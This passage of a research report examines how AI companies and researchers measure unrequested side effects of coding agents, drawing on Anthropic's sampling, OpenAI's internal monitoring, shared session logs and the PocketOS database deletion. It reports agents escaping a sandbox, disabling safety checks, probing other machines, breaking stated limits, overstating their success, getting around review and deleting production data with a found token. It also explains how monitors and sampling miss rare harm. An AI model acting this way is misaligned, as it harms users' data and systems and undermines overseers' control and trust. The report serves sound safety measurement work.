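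Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may assign a disproportionate share of the complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible, and under either, people supervise agents least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

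#### Tests, isolated calls and missing outcomes

The group with the highest published risk score (6.0, with an autonomy score of 8.0) consisted of calls that hid ways to leak access keys inside ordinary-looking software. Anthropic expects that many calls of this kind came from evaluations, which test whether a model will do something harmful. A good evaluation closely imitates a real situation, so Claude often can't tell from the transcript which one it is reading. It also can't tell whether an agent's financial trades went through. Similarly, if a tester has set up an email tool to record messages without sending them, the call looks irreversible even though no email was sent.

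The top of the risk scale is therefore a poor place to look for side effects. People testing for theft or sabotage produce dramatic transcripts, while ordinary accidents happen in routine work such as fixing tests, tidying folders and deploying updates. The calls behind those accidents would be scattered through large groups with modest risk scores.

Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests from the same agent, so when Claude judged a call, it could read what came before but not what came after. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup of a database and, twenty calls later, overwrites the database itself. The deletion looks like housekeeping because the original data still exists at that point. The overwrite looks like a routine update unless the earlier deletion is still in the conversation and Claude connects the two. A random sample of calls will usually include neither,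 and if it includes only the deletion, nothing in the record shows that the user lost any data.

Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits files 400 times is far more likely to appear in the sample than one that books a table in three calls, which is partly why software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. The 0.8% is a share of actions, so the share of sessions with an irreversible action could be much higher. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about 27% of sessions with forty calls would contain at least one. They probably cluster in particular kinds of work, such as customer email, which would lower that figure.

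Some irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending an email that a customer was waiting for or deleting a temporary file that nobody needs. An agent that breaks a live website for an hour has done harm even if a developer can restore the previous version. To turn the 0.8% into a rate of side effects, Anthropic would also need to label whether each action did damage and whether the user had asked for it. Human annotators often disagree about both.

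### Why rare harm disappears

Grouping transcripts is designed to find common patterns. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behavior, even when a single case could be very serious, and that it can't prove a behavior is absent.

Suppose agents deleted the wrong folder in twelve sessions of a large sample. If the facet question brought out the deletions, the twelve sessions might form their own group, but a minimum group size of, say, fifty would remove it. More likely, k-means would put them into much larger groups about failing tests or old files, because it assigns every conversation to a group. The model that names a group reads only 50 of its summaries and is instructed to describe what most of them have in common. If one in a thousand of the group's conversations involved a wrong deletion, the chance that the 50 summaries included even one would be about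 5%.

Averages also hide rare events. If 995 of the 1,000 tool calls in a group have a risk score of 2 and five have a score of 9, the group's average is 2.04, almost the same as it would be without the five high-risk calls. Anthropic also applied minimum group sizes in the February study, and notes that tasks performed by only a few customers will not appear in the results.

Companies can see more than they publish. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it omits the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized employees can trace results back to accounts. In those runs, Tamkin and colleagues compared a model's ratings of concern with flags from Anthropic's automated safety classifiers. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations, but the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in one group about extreme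 fiction and 31% in another about unconstrained role-play. The chance of a flag evidently depends on the type of conversation, so flagged sessions, such as those in Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode, are unlikely to be a random sample of the sessions that deserved a flag.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A company can avoid the problems with grouping by having a model label every session or call and publishing the percentage with a given label. But when the event is rare, even a very accurate model can produce a badly wrong percentage.

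Suppose a model labels each tool call as irreversible or not. Its sensitivity is the share of truly irreversible calls that it labels as irreversible. Its specificity is the share of other calls that it correctly leaves unlabeled. The calls that end up with the label are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

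Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the observed rate of 0.8% and an assumed sensitivity of 80%, the true rate would be about 0.88% (0.007 / 0.799) if specificity is 99.9%, and about 0.38% (0.003 / 0.795) if it is 99.5%. The sensitivity and specificity values are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on specificity.

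| Assumed specificity | True rate, if 0.8% is observed | Share of labels that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.88% | 12% |
| 99.7% | 0.63% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.38% | 62% |
| 99.3% | 0.13% | 87% |
| 99.2% | 0% | 100% |

All of these specificities would look excellent in most other uses, but the conclusion changes from "slightly more common than it appears" in the first row to "every case is a mistake" in the last. Below 99.2%, the formula gives a negative rate, so the assumed specificity can't be right. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the rate in the first row would rise from 0.88% to about 1.17%.

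Measuring specificity this finely requires checking many calls. Suppose reviewers checked 200 ordinary calls, the number of conversations in Clio's manual review, and found no false alarms. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, nearly twice the entire observed rate. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 ordinary calls without finding a false alarm.

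Unrequested damage is probably much rarer than irreversible action, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the calls a model flags. Suppose it happens in one call in 10,000 and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million calls, the model would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong. If a new safeguard then halved the number of harmful calls, the number of flags would fall only from roughly 1,080 to 1,040, and a small change in the model's error rate could easily hide the improvement.

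The usual remedy is to have a person read the flagged cases, but Anthropic says that privacy constraints prevent it from manually inspecting the customer data behind this study. Otherwise, a person could feasibly read a thousand calls and remove the false alarms, which would leave a credible count of the harms that the model flagged correctly. That count would still be a minimum, because it would omit the other 20 harms, which were in calls that the model did not flag and nobody would review. Anthropic could use a stronger model for the second reading, although two models may well make the same mistakes, especially about whether the user had consented.

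### When companies watch their own agents

AI companies also run agents for their own employees. Many of these limits don't apply to this internal use, because the company can read whole transcripts, count every session, and ask employees what they wanted the agent to do.

Internal transcripts can also help measure a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic says it validated its labels for tool calls against internal data where possible. But an error rate measured on engineers' sessions may not hold for a customer's sales agent. If specificity were 99.9% inside the company and 99.5% outside, applying the internal figure to customers would more than double the estimated rate of irreversible actions.

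OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of what such monitoring can find. OpenAI had given some employees limited access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that tests before deployment had not detected. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

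In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub and got past its sandbox to do so. No attacker was involved, so this counts as a side effect. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. A tool-call classifier might well have labeled the submission reversible, since anyone can close one on GitHub, but OpenAI couldn't take back what people had learned from it.

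In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. This is evidence from real use of the weakness in Anthropic's sample of separate calls. OpenAI now monitors whole sessions because a reviewer who sees the full session can compare what the agent is working toward with what the user asked for.

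OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. Its examples include the following:

- The model started a second agent session with the safety checks switched off, although it could have done the task without switching them off.
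- It noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and went exploring on its owner's other machines. It also tried, without success, to get into machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands were hanging, it tried to shut down every process that it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and never ran.

The last of these was a near miss. Nobody lost anything, so no user would have reported it, but the command could have ended hours of unfinished work if it had run. Someone who grades severity by outcome will call it minor, but someone who grades by what the agent tried to do may not. A company that publishes severity levels therefore needs to explain which standard it uses, particularly if it wants to compare years.

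The replay is encouraging but weak evidence of how well the safeguards work in general. OpenAI replayed only a few situations, which it chose because the model had already failed in them, and it had used those failures to design its new tests. It also acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, because of randomness and because the environments couldn't be recreated perfectly. OpenAI also reports that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. This is more relevant to ordinary work, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of sessions, which the post doesn't give.

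That omission is frustrating because OpenAI is well placed to know. The snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues published includes its own denominator, but it counts requests for approval, not harm. With the number of sessions, the number of confirmed side effects and a clear definition of each severity level, OpenAI could publish a real rate of side effects.

Alert counts would be a poor substitute. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards cautious and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such adjustments would lower the number of alerts even if the agents behaved the same way. A company that watches its agents closely could also look worse than one that barely watches them, because a stricter monitor would produce more alerts from the same behavior.

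Even an accurate internal rate would apply only partly to customers. OpenAI built this experimental model for persistence, which led it to keep trying where the company's earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. AI company employees also know the tools better than most users do and have security teams to support them, but they often work with newer models and give them harder tasks. It isn't clear whether these differences, on balance, make side effects more or less common than among customers. The types of failure probably carry over better than the rates, since any agent that keeps working for hours has more opportunities to take an unwanted action.

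Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact information on some subjects, including customer data. METR is therefore better placed to report on side effects from agents used by Anthropic's staff than from those used by customers, who make up most of its users.

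## Shared session logs in which developers correct the agent

Few outside researchers get the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR, so most depend on developers who publish their own sessions. SpecStory saves its logs in the project folder. Another tool, Entire.io, copies each session to a separate branch of the project's repository (its stored files and their history) and links the session to the commit, or saved set of changes, it produced. Researchers search GitHub for these folders and branches and download them.

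Shared session logs let anyone read what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the user reacted, which a company's published totals don't show. Unlike complaints filed as GitHub issues, the logs also include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so readers can calculate what share of the logged sessions involved harm.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of sessions built from Entire.io logs. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. The collection keeps growing, and the September version has more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April.

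### Which sessions go missing

A session enters the collection only if the developer commits something from it. Baumann and colleagues point out that when a user abandons an agent's work entirely, the log never becomes public. A model rated the collected sessions 73 out of 100 for success, on average. If abandoned sessions made up a tenth of the total and scored zero, the average would fall to 66.

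Developers have good reason to abandon a session after a bad side effect, so the collection probably misses harmful sessions more often than ordinary ones. Some side effects could also destroy the evidence. For example, an agent that deletes a whole project folder would probably also delete SpecStory's record of the deletion.

The developers are also unusual. They work on public projects and adopted a new logging tool early, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, warn that cost affects who uses agents and how. Open-source contributors often pay for their own subscriptions, while some companies can justify more than $1,000 per developer per month. Public logs therefore probably contain too few of the long, expensive runs that give an agent the most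 chances to damage something. Robbes and colleagues suggest looking for open-source projects with many corporate contributors, which should be closer to industrial use.

### Interruptions and pushback

Baumann and colleagues counted how often developers objected to what Claude Code was doing. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns while the agent was still working and pushed back in their next message after another 45.7%, so they objected to about half of all turns. Both rates stayed roughly level from January to September 2026.

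A model sorted the pushback into corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and reports that something didn't work ("I get a 404 now"). These categories don't distinguish damage from dissatisfaction, so a developer who lost a folder and one who dislikes a new button would each count as pushing back once. Corrections also include users changing their minds, so "actually, let's do X instead" counts even if the agent did what it was told.

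The model's labels were also fairly inaccurate. On 100 test prompts, its labels for whether a message was pushback matched those of human experts 79% of the time, while two humans working separately agreed 94% of the time. If the model mislabeled the same share of pushback messages as of other messages, the true rate of pushback would be about 43%, and the errors would hardly affect the result. But if every error were a false alarm, the true rate would be about 25%, and if every error were a miss, it would be about 67%.

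Interruptions are easier to count because they are marked in the log, but counting them doesn't measure harm any better. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and ask to start work, although such requests make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Those users stopped the agent before it had changed anything. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject many plans, and some interruptions are therefore evidence of harm avoided.

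Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in the shared logs, which they call surprising. Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. They seem to have counted only questions asked through a dedicated tool, not those at the end of an ordinary reply, which could explain much of the gap.

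### From complaints to episodes

Tang and colleagues examined what developers were objecting to and what problems this had caused them. They combined 14,789 SpecStory sessions with 5,785 from an early version of SWE-chat, giving 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The SpecStory sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026. The team collected them using the same method as *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 11,579 sessions in code editors.

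The study's unit of analysis is the episode, a breakdown that the developer corrected or objected to. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may only make sense next to an instruction in the third. For each episode, it wrote a short description and attached quotations with turn numbers. To keep long sessions manageable, the software cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving as few as 500 characters per turn in the longest sessions, but it kept the developer's messages in full.

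That cut could hide side effects, because the missing middle may contain a destructive command. Tang and colleagues repeated the extraction on 30 sessions without cutting anything, and 82% of the episodes found in either run appeared in both. They conclude that the cuts rarely matter. That is probably right for episodes in general, because the developer's complaint remains after the cut, but 30 sessions are too few to show how the cuts affect rare kinds of episodes.

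The first pass produced 29,896 episodes, and many of them were wrong. The model sometimes flagged behavior that the developer had not minded, or marked something as not done when the agent may have done it outside the visible chat. A second pass checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 episodes (53.9%).

Two experts then reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% genuine (95% confidence interval, 89% to 96%). The strictness of the second pass seems justified. With looser instructions, it kept many more episodes, but 27 of the 30 extra ones the researchers checked were false.

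The resulting measure is much narrower than pushback in SWE-chat. Command-line sessions, which include all those from SWE-chat, had about five episodes per 100 user messages, while Tang and colleagues cite a pushback rate of 41% for the early SWE-chat release. Both numbers are based on developers' objections but differ by a factor of about eight, partly because an episode can cover several complaints about the same problem and needs quotations to support it. Either number is hard to interpret as the rate at which developers correct their agents without knowing how the researchers counted.

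### What the developers objected to

GPT-5.4 also labeled each episode by what went wrong, and an episode could have more than one label. Three of the labels bear on side effects:

- **Violated constraints (38.33% of episodes).** The agent broke a rule that the developer had stated. Many cases are merely annoying, such as asking for confirmation after being told not to. In more serious ones, the agent ran destructive commands without authorization, including changes to cloud services that put user data at risk.
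- **Overreach (10.20%).** The agent did more than the developer had asked. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent took the question as a request to change it. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.
- **Inaccurate self-reports (22.58%).** The agent misdescribed its own work, usually by claiming success too early. A false report isn't a side effect, but a user who believes it has less reason to check for one.

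The model classified 90.50% of episodes as causing the developer only extra work or a loss of trust. It classified 1,372 as damaging the code or some other system, about one for every 15 sessions. It rated 1,361 of these as easy to reverse and 11 as hard to reverse.

Most of the 1,372 aren't side effects in the sense used here. About 1,040 affected only the code the agent was working on, often by breaking a build or failing a test. In one, a developer asked for more tests and the agent wrote one that checked for the wrong answer, which is a bug in requested work. The other 332 or so, about one for every 62 sessions, affected the rest of the project, the computer's configuration or outside systems. In one of these, an agent put the wrong page on a live website, and in another, an agent committed work to the wrong branch. This lower rate is probably a better estimate of visible side effects,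 although it misses overreach within the code the agent was working on.

Developers seem to have prevented some of the damage. The conversation shows that the problem was fixed in only 9.33% of episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed it after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on developers watching. That may well be true, but the 91.49% is weak support because the study's definition nearly guarantees a high percentage. The study includes an episode only if the developer objected, so it would usually miss an agent that noticed its own mistake and quietly repaired it.

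Causes are less clear from the logs. The model couldn't determine a cause for 27% of episodes, and another 36% got a label that means little more than that the agent didn't follow a clear instruction.

### The eleven cases that were hard to reverse

In most of the eleven cases, the agent exceeded an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do. One agent finalized a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's Git history (the record of its past versions) and deleted work the developer hadn't yet committed. A third downgraded core packages in an environment for training models. The damage was to outside systems in five cases, other parts of the project in four, the computer's configuration in one, and the code being worked on in one.

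The case that Tang and colleagues describe in most detail involved Cognito, a cloud service that stores an app's user accounts. The developer wanted to let people log in without a password. The agent made a configuration change that replaced the account store, losing the existing user data. Its later changes would have deleted the store again. The developer undid the code changes, had to recover what they could by hand, and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

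The labels fit loosely even in this case. The model classified it as a violation of a stated constraint, but described the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible.

Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,870, but with so few cases, chance alone could have produced a noticeably different count. If the cases are independent, the count is compatible with underlying rates from roughly one per 3,750 sessions to one per 1,050 (a 95% Poisson interval of about 5.5 to 19.7 expected cases).

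The cases probably aren't independent. When one session in a repository contained an episode of any kind, the next session contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. If serious damage also clusters in certain projects, the true interval is wider. The eleven cases are counted by episode, so two of them could come from the same session.

#### How far the labels can be trusted

The interval also assumes that the model graded severity correctly, which is doubtful. Tang and colleagues compared its severity labels with experts' labels on 100 episodes, and only 64% matched. The experts also often disagreed with each other, so part of the problem is that a conversation contains too little information to judge damage.

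The 64% figure isn't relevant to the eleven serious cases. If about one episode in 1,465 is hard to reverse, a random sample of 100 has a 93% chance of containing none, so the test was very unlikely to measure whether the model recognizes serious damage.

Mislabeling even a small share of the milder cases would change the result a great deal. If 2% of the 1,361 episodes labeled easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, there would be 27 additional serious cases, and the rate would rise to about one per 540 sessions. Some of the eleven cases labeled serious could also be milder than that, which would lower the rate. Eleven cases are few enough for a person to check, and Tang and colleagues evidently looked at them, since they describe what most involved. But they don't report how many an expert would have graded the same way.

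The researchers repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. It found a similar number of episodes, 362, and fewer than 2% of them involved hard-to-reverse damage. That could mean up to seven cases in 500 sessions, or one per 71, which is about 26 times the main estimate. The check therefore rules out very high rates but can't confirm that the rate is low.

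The count of 1,372 cases of damage is uncertain for a similar reason. The two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had only wasted effort or had also done reversible damage, and GPT-5.4 labeled fewer episodes as damaging. If a tenth of the episodes that it labeled as only wasting effort had really damaged something, the total would more than double.

#### Harm that drew no complaint

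The study would miss the deleted data folder in the earlier example, because the developer didn't discover the loss until days later. It would also miss repairs that developers made without mentioning them, which may be common because developers often edit the code themselves. *SWE-Touch* (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. Many of those changes were surely ordinary work, but any of those sessions could include an unmentioned repair.

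About 15% of the rejected episodes, or roughly 2,060, described an unrequested action that drew no visible objection, compared with about 1,640 episodes of overreach that were kept. Some of the 2,060 were probably welcome extras, and others may have been damage that the developer never noticed, but a rule based on complaints can't distinguish between them.

A model can also judge agents without relying on developers' complaints. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research organization Transluce, used this method on 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce itself. The model compared what each agent told the user with the agent's tool results, and a second model then challenged every case marked severe. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent seriously overstated its success. A similar share contained a serious attempt to get around some form of review.

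This approach can detect problems that the user missed, but it also has trouble judging severity. Transluce's researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the full codebase. They sometimes had to go by the user's reaction, which wasn't dependable either because some users retracted their complaints. A few people can also skew counts of rare events. In Transluce's results, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of getting around review, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about reviewing code, which gave the agents more rules to break.

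The figure of one per 1,870 sessions counts only damage that a developer noticed and complained about in the same session, that a model graded as hard to reverse, and that appeared in a log the developer chose to publish. The overall rate of hard-to-reverse damage is probably higher, because most of the missing cases would add to the count, but these logs can't show by how much.

### Editors and the command line

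The episodes differ considerably between agents that developers use inside a code editor and those they use from the command line, where they tend to hand over broader tasks. The damage counts in this table are approximate because they are based on the percentages that Tang and colleagues published.

| | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12,200 | 8,350 |
| Episodes with a violated constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
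| Episodes with overreach | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Episodes with an inaccurate self-report | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Episodes with faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Episodes that damaged a system | 937 | 435 |
| Damage beyond the code being worked on | 153 | 179 |
| Damage to outside systems | 15 | 34 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 5 | 6 |

Agents in editors more often wrote faulty code, while agents on the command line more often broke the developer's rules and damaged outside systems. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because command-line agents do a wider range of work, such as deploying software and calling outside services. Damage to outside systems occurred about once per 250 sessions on the command line and once per 800 in editors. The difference in hard-to-reverse damage, six cases against five, is far too small to support any conclusion.

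But command-line sessions are longer, so the agent has more chances to do harm. The median session has five user messages, compared with three in editors, and the longest 5% have at least 59, compared with 25. If the published numbers of episodes per message are averages over all messages, command-line sessions had about twice as many messages on average as editor sessions. Damage beyond the code being worked on would then be slightly less common per message on the command line than in editors. Damage to outside systems would still be more common, at about 1.6 times the editor rate per message, compared with more than three times per session.

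The settings also differ in which agents people used and what they asked for. People can easily correct a line of code by hand in an editor, so small coding errors there are more likely to go unmentioned. Tang and colleagues found differences in the same directions when they compared only SpecStory sessions, which removes variation between the two sources of logs. That makes the observed contrast more credible, but it doesn't show that moving a given task from an editor to the command line would make it riskier.

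### A falling rate and a rising share

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share doesn't necessarily mean that these problems became more common or that agents got worse at following rules.

One kind of problem makes up a growing share of episodes whenever it declines more slowly than the rest. In a hypothetical example, 100 messages once produced 20 episodes, six of which were violated constraints. Later, 100 messages produce ten episodes, of which an average of 4.5 are violated constraints. The share of violated constraints has risen from 30% to 45%, but developers run into them a quarter less often.

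A shift from editors to the command line could also reduce episodes per message and raise the share that involve violated constraints, even if the agents did not change. Command-line sessions had fewer episodes per message than editor sessions (0.051 against 0.132), but a larger share of those episodes involved violated constraints. Most of the command-line sessions come from late in the study. If the command line went from 10% of messages to 70% and the rates within each setting stayed the same, episodes per message would fall by about 39% overall, while the share with violated constraints would rise from 33% to 40%.

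Tang and colleagues tested whether the move to the command line explained the trends in shares by calculating them separately for each setting. The share of violated constraints rose significantly in both, so the move can't be the whole explanation. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the overall rise may come largely from the changing mix of settings. The published check covers only the shares, not the overall rate of episodes, so the changing mix could also explain part of the fall in that rate.

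Even a trend within one setting could reflect changes in developers' behavior rather than in the models. Developers may have handed over harder tasks, written more rules for agents to break, or stopped complaining about small problems. Use did change in SWE-chat, where the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

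The collections also change between releases. From the April release of SWE-chat to the September release, the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%. Part of that increase could come from a different set of projects and agents rather than from better models.

These logs make it hard to compare models directly. SpecStory's files don't record which model the developer was using, and in SWE-chat about 95% of responses with a recorded model came from Anthropic's Claude models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page presents the data as a measure of whether developers accept an agent's work, but it notes that exactly one system answered each prompt, so models can't be compared on the same request. If developers give their hardest problems to the newest model, that model could draw more complaints than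 an older one even if it is better.

Robbes and colleagues give an example of how a difference in workflow can look like a difference in quality. In October 2025, a public website that tracks proposed code changes reported that developers accepted 86.6% of those from Codex and 63.2% of those from GitHub's Copilot. But Copilot tends to publish unfinished drafts and revise them in public, while Codex does more of its revising in private. Leaving out the drafts raised Copilot's figure to 93.1%. Claude Code was among the most widely used agents but was missing from the ranking, because until shortly before then it hadn't submitted its work as proposed changes.

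The guide by Robbes and colleagues also proposes ways to use public traces. Model release dates are known, so researchers could compare agents' work from just before and just after a release, at least for agents tied to one company's models. Some projects publish configuration files that record which actions the agent may take without asking. Researchers could match those files to session logs to compare closely supervised agents with those given more freedom, although many developers keep such settings private. The guide also recommends repeating studies as agents change and publishing the data behind them. Tang and colleagues have released their labels for every episode along with details of each session, so anyone could now work out whether violated constraints per message rose or fell.

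## Individual incident reports

A user who loses data can write about the accident even if no shared log recorded it. These accounts sometimes include the exact command that did the damage and describe the resulting losses. But the writers are often angry, and they have usually seen only the user's side of the system.

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is unusually well documented because the company that stored the data published an account too.

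### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X.

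According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of cloud storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets software send commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage.

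The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the `volumeDelete` command and the volume's ID. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It removed the production database and the backups stored with it.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct records from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered.

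Railway restored the deleted data about two days after the deletion. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper got involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He reproduces the agent's request and confirms that the API ran it immediately, with no way to undo it. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, also by Abdelwahab, describes the dashboard process. The system checks that the user is an administrator, schedules the deletion, emails the other administrators, and destroys the data only if nobody cancels in time. The agent's request went through an older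 route that skipped the delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

### What Railway could confirm

The best-supported parts of the story are those Railway could check in its own systems: the request, the token's level of access, the state of the backups and the recovery. Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had a reputation to protect, so their agreement that the data was recovered is strong evidence.

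Crane is the only witness to what happened on PocketOS's side. Railway couldn't observe the task, the credential mismatch or the rules the agent was working under. Even the claim that an agent sent the request probably depends on Crane's account, since Abdelwahab says the API handled it exactly as it would a request from an automated script.

Crane's post quotes the command and the agent's later explanation, but leaves out the rest of the session and whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Auto-Run may have been on, giving nobody a chance to refuse the command, or somebody may have clicked through an approval prompt. The difference matters for studying how autonomy affects harm. Cursor or Anthropic might have been able to clarify which happened, but Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), had seen no statement from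 either.

A first-hand account can also be unreliable about things the writer saw. In his post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper and later complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out". The first reply may have been private, or Crane may have judged Cooper more harshly while his data was missing.

### Where the published accounts conflict

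Business Today's article *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task as "routine infrastructure optimisation" and reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither Crane nor Railway gives these details, and Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The incident's classification depends on whether there was a cleanup command. If there was, the incident resembles the ambiguous request to clean up old branches in Anthropic's incident log. Otherwise, the agent took a destructive step that nobody had asked for in any form.

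The accounts also differ on how the agent got the credential. Crane says the agent went looking for a token and found one, while Business Today reports that PocketOS had granted it access through an API key. Cooper's statement to ABC News also says the agent was "granted" a token with full permissions. Someone classifying the incident could reasonably label Crane's version as misuse of a credential and the other as excessive permissions.

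Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, including one restricted to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's setup page didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong that a token can't be limited to one environment, but he has a point about operations, because none of the tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited to managing domains.

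Reports conflict on whether the data was recovered, mostly because of timing. The first Tom's Hardware report, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), describes the database's "irretrievable destruction". Its follow-up a few days later says that Railway restored the data, "apparently in full". The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* says that significant gaps persist, and Techzine says that data from recent months could not be fully recovered. Both of these accounts match Crane's first post but not what he and Railway said later.

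Railway also disputes that all the backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy the company used for the recovery. Crane's claim was reasonable given what he could see, but it wasn't a reliable account of which backups existed.

A dataset would also pick up smaller errors in these accounts. Leib describes Cursor as a Railway product, and The Indian Express calls PocketOS a car rental business. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. His customers were already working again from the old backup, with gaps in their records.

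Someone coding this incident from Business Today would record a misread cleanup request, authorized access and recovered data, while someone using Techzine would record an unrequested action, a token with unexpectedly broad permissions and permanent loss. They could disagree on all three points even if both followed the same codebook perfectly. Tests of agreement between coders don't detect this problem if everyone reads the same article.

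More articles may not add independent evidence, because most of them retell Crane's post. Someone coding the incident would do better to find the earliest first-hand account, note who was in a position to know each fact, and check again some weeks later for corrections. If only the user could know a fact, "reported by the user" is a more accurate label than "confirmed". The databases that list such cases depend heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery, while the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records only "significant data loss".

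The coder also has to decide when to measure severity. PocketOS's customers lost access to up to three months of records for about two days, which was serious, but apparently no data was permanently lost. Coders can reasonably measure either the temporary loss or the final loss, as long as they do so consistently across the dataset.

### The agent's "confession"

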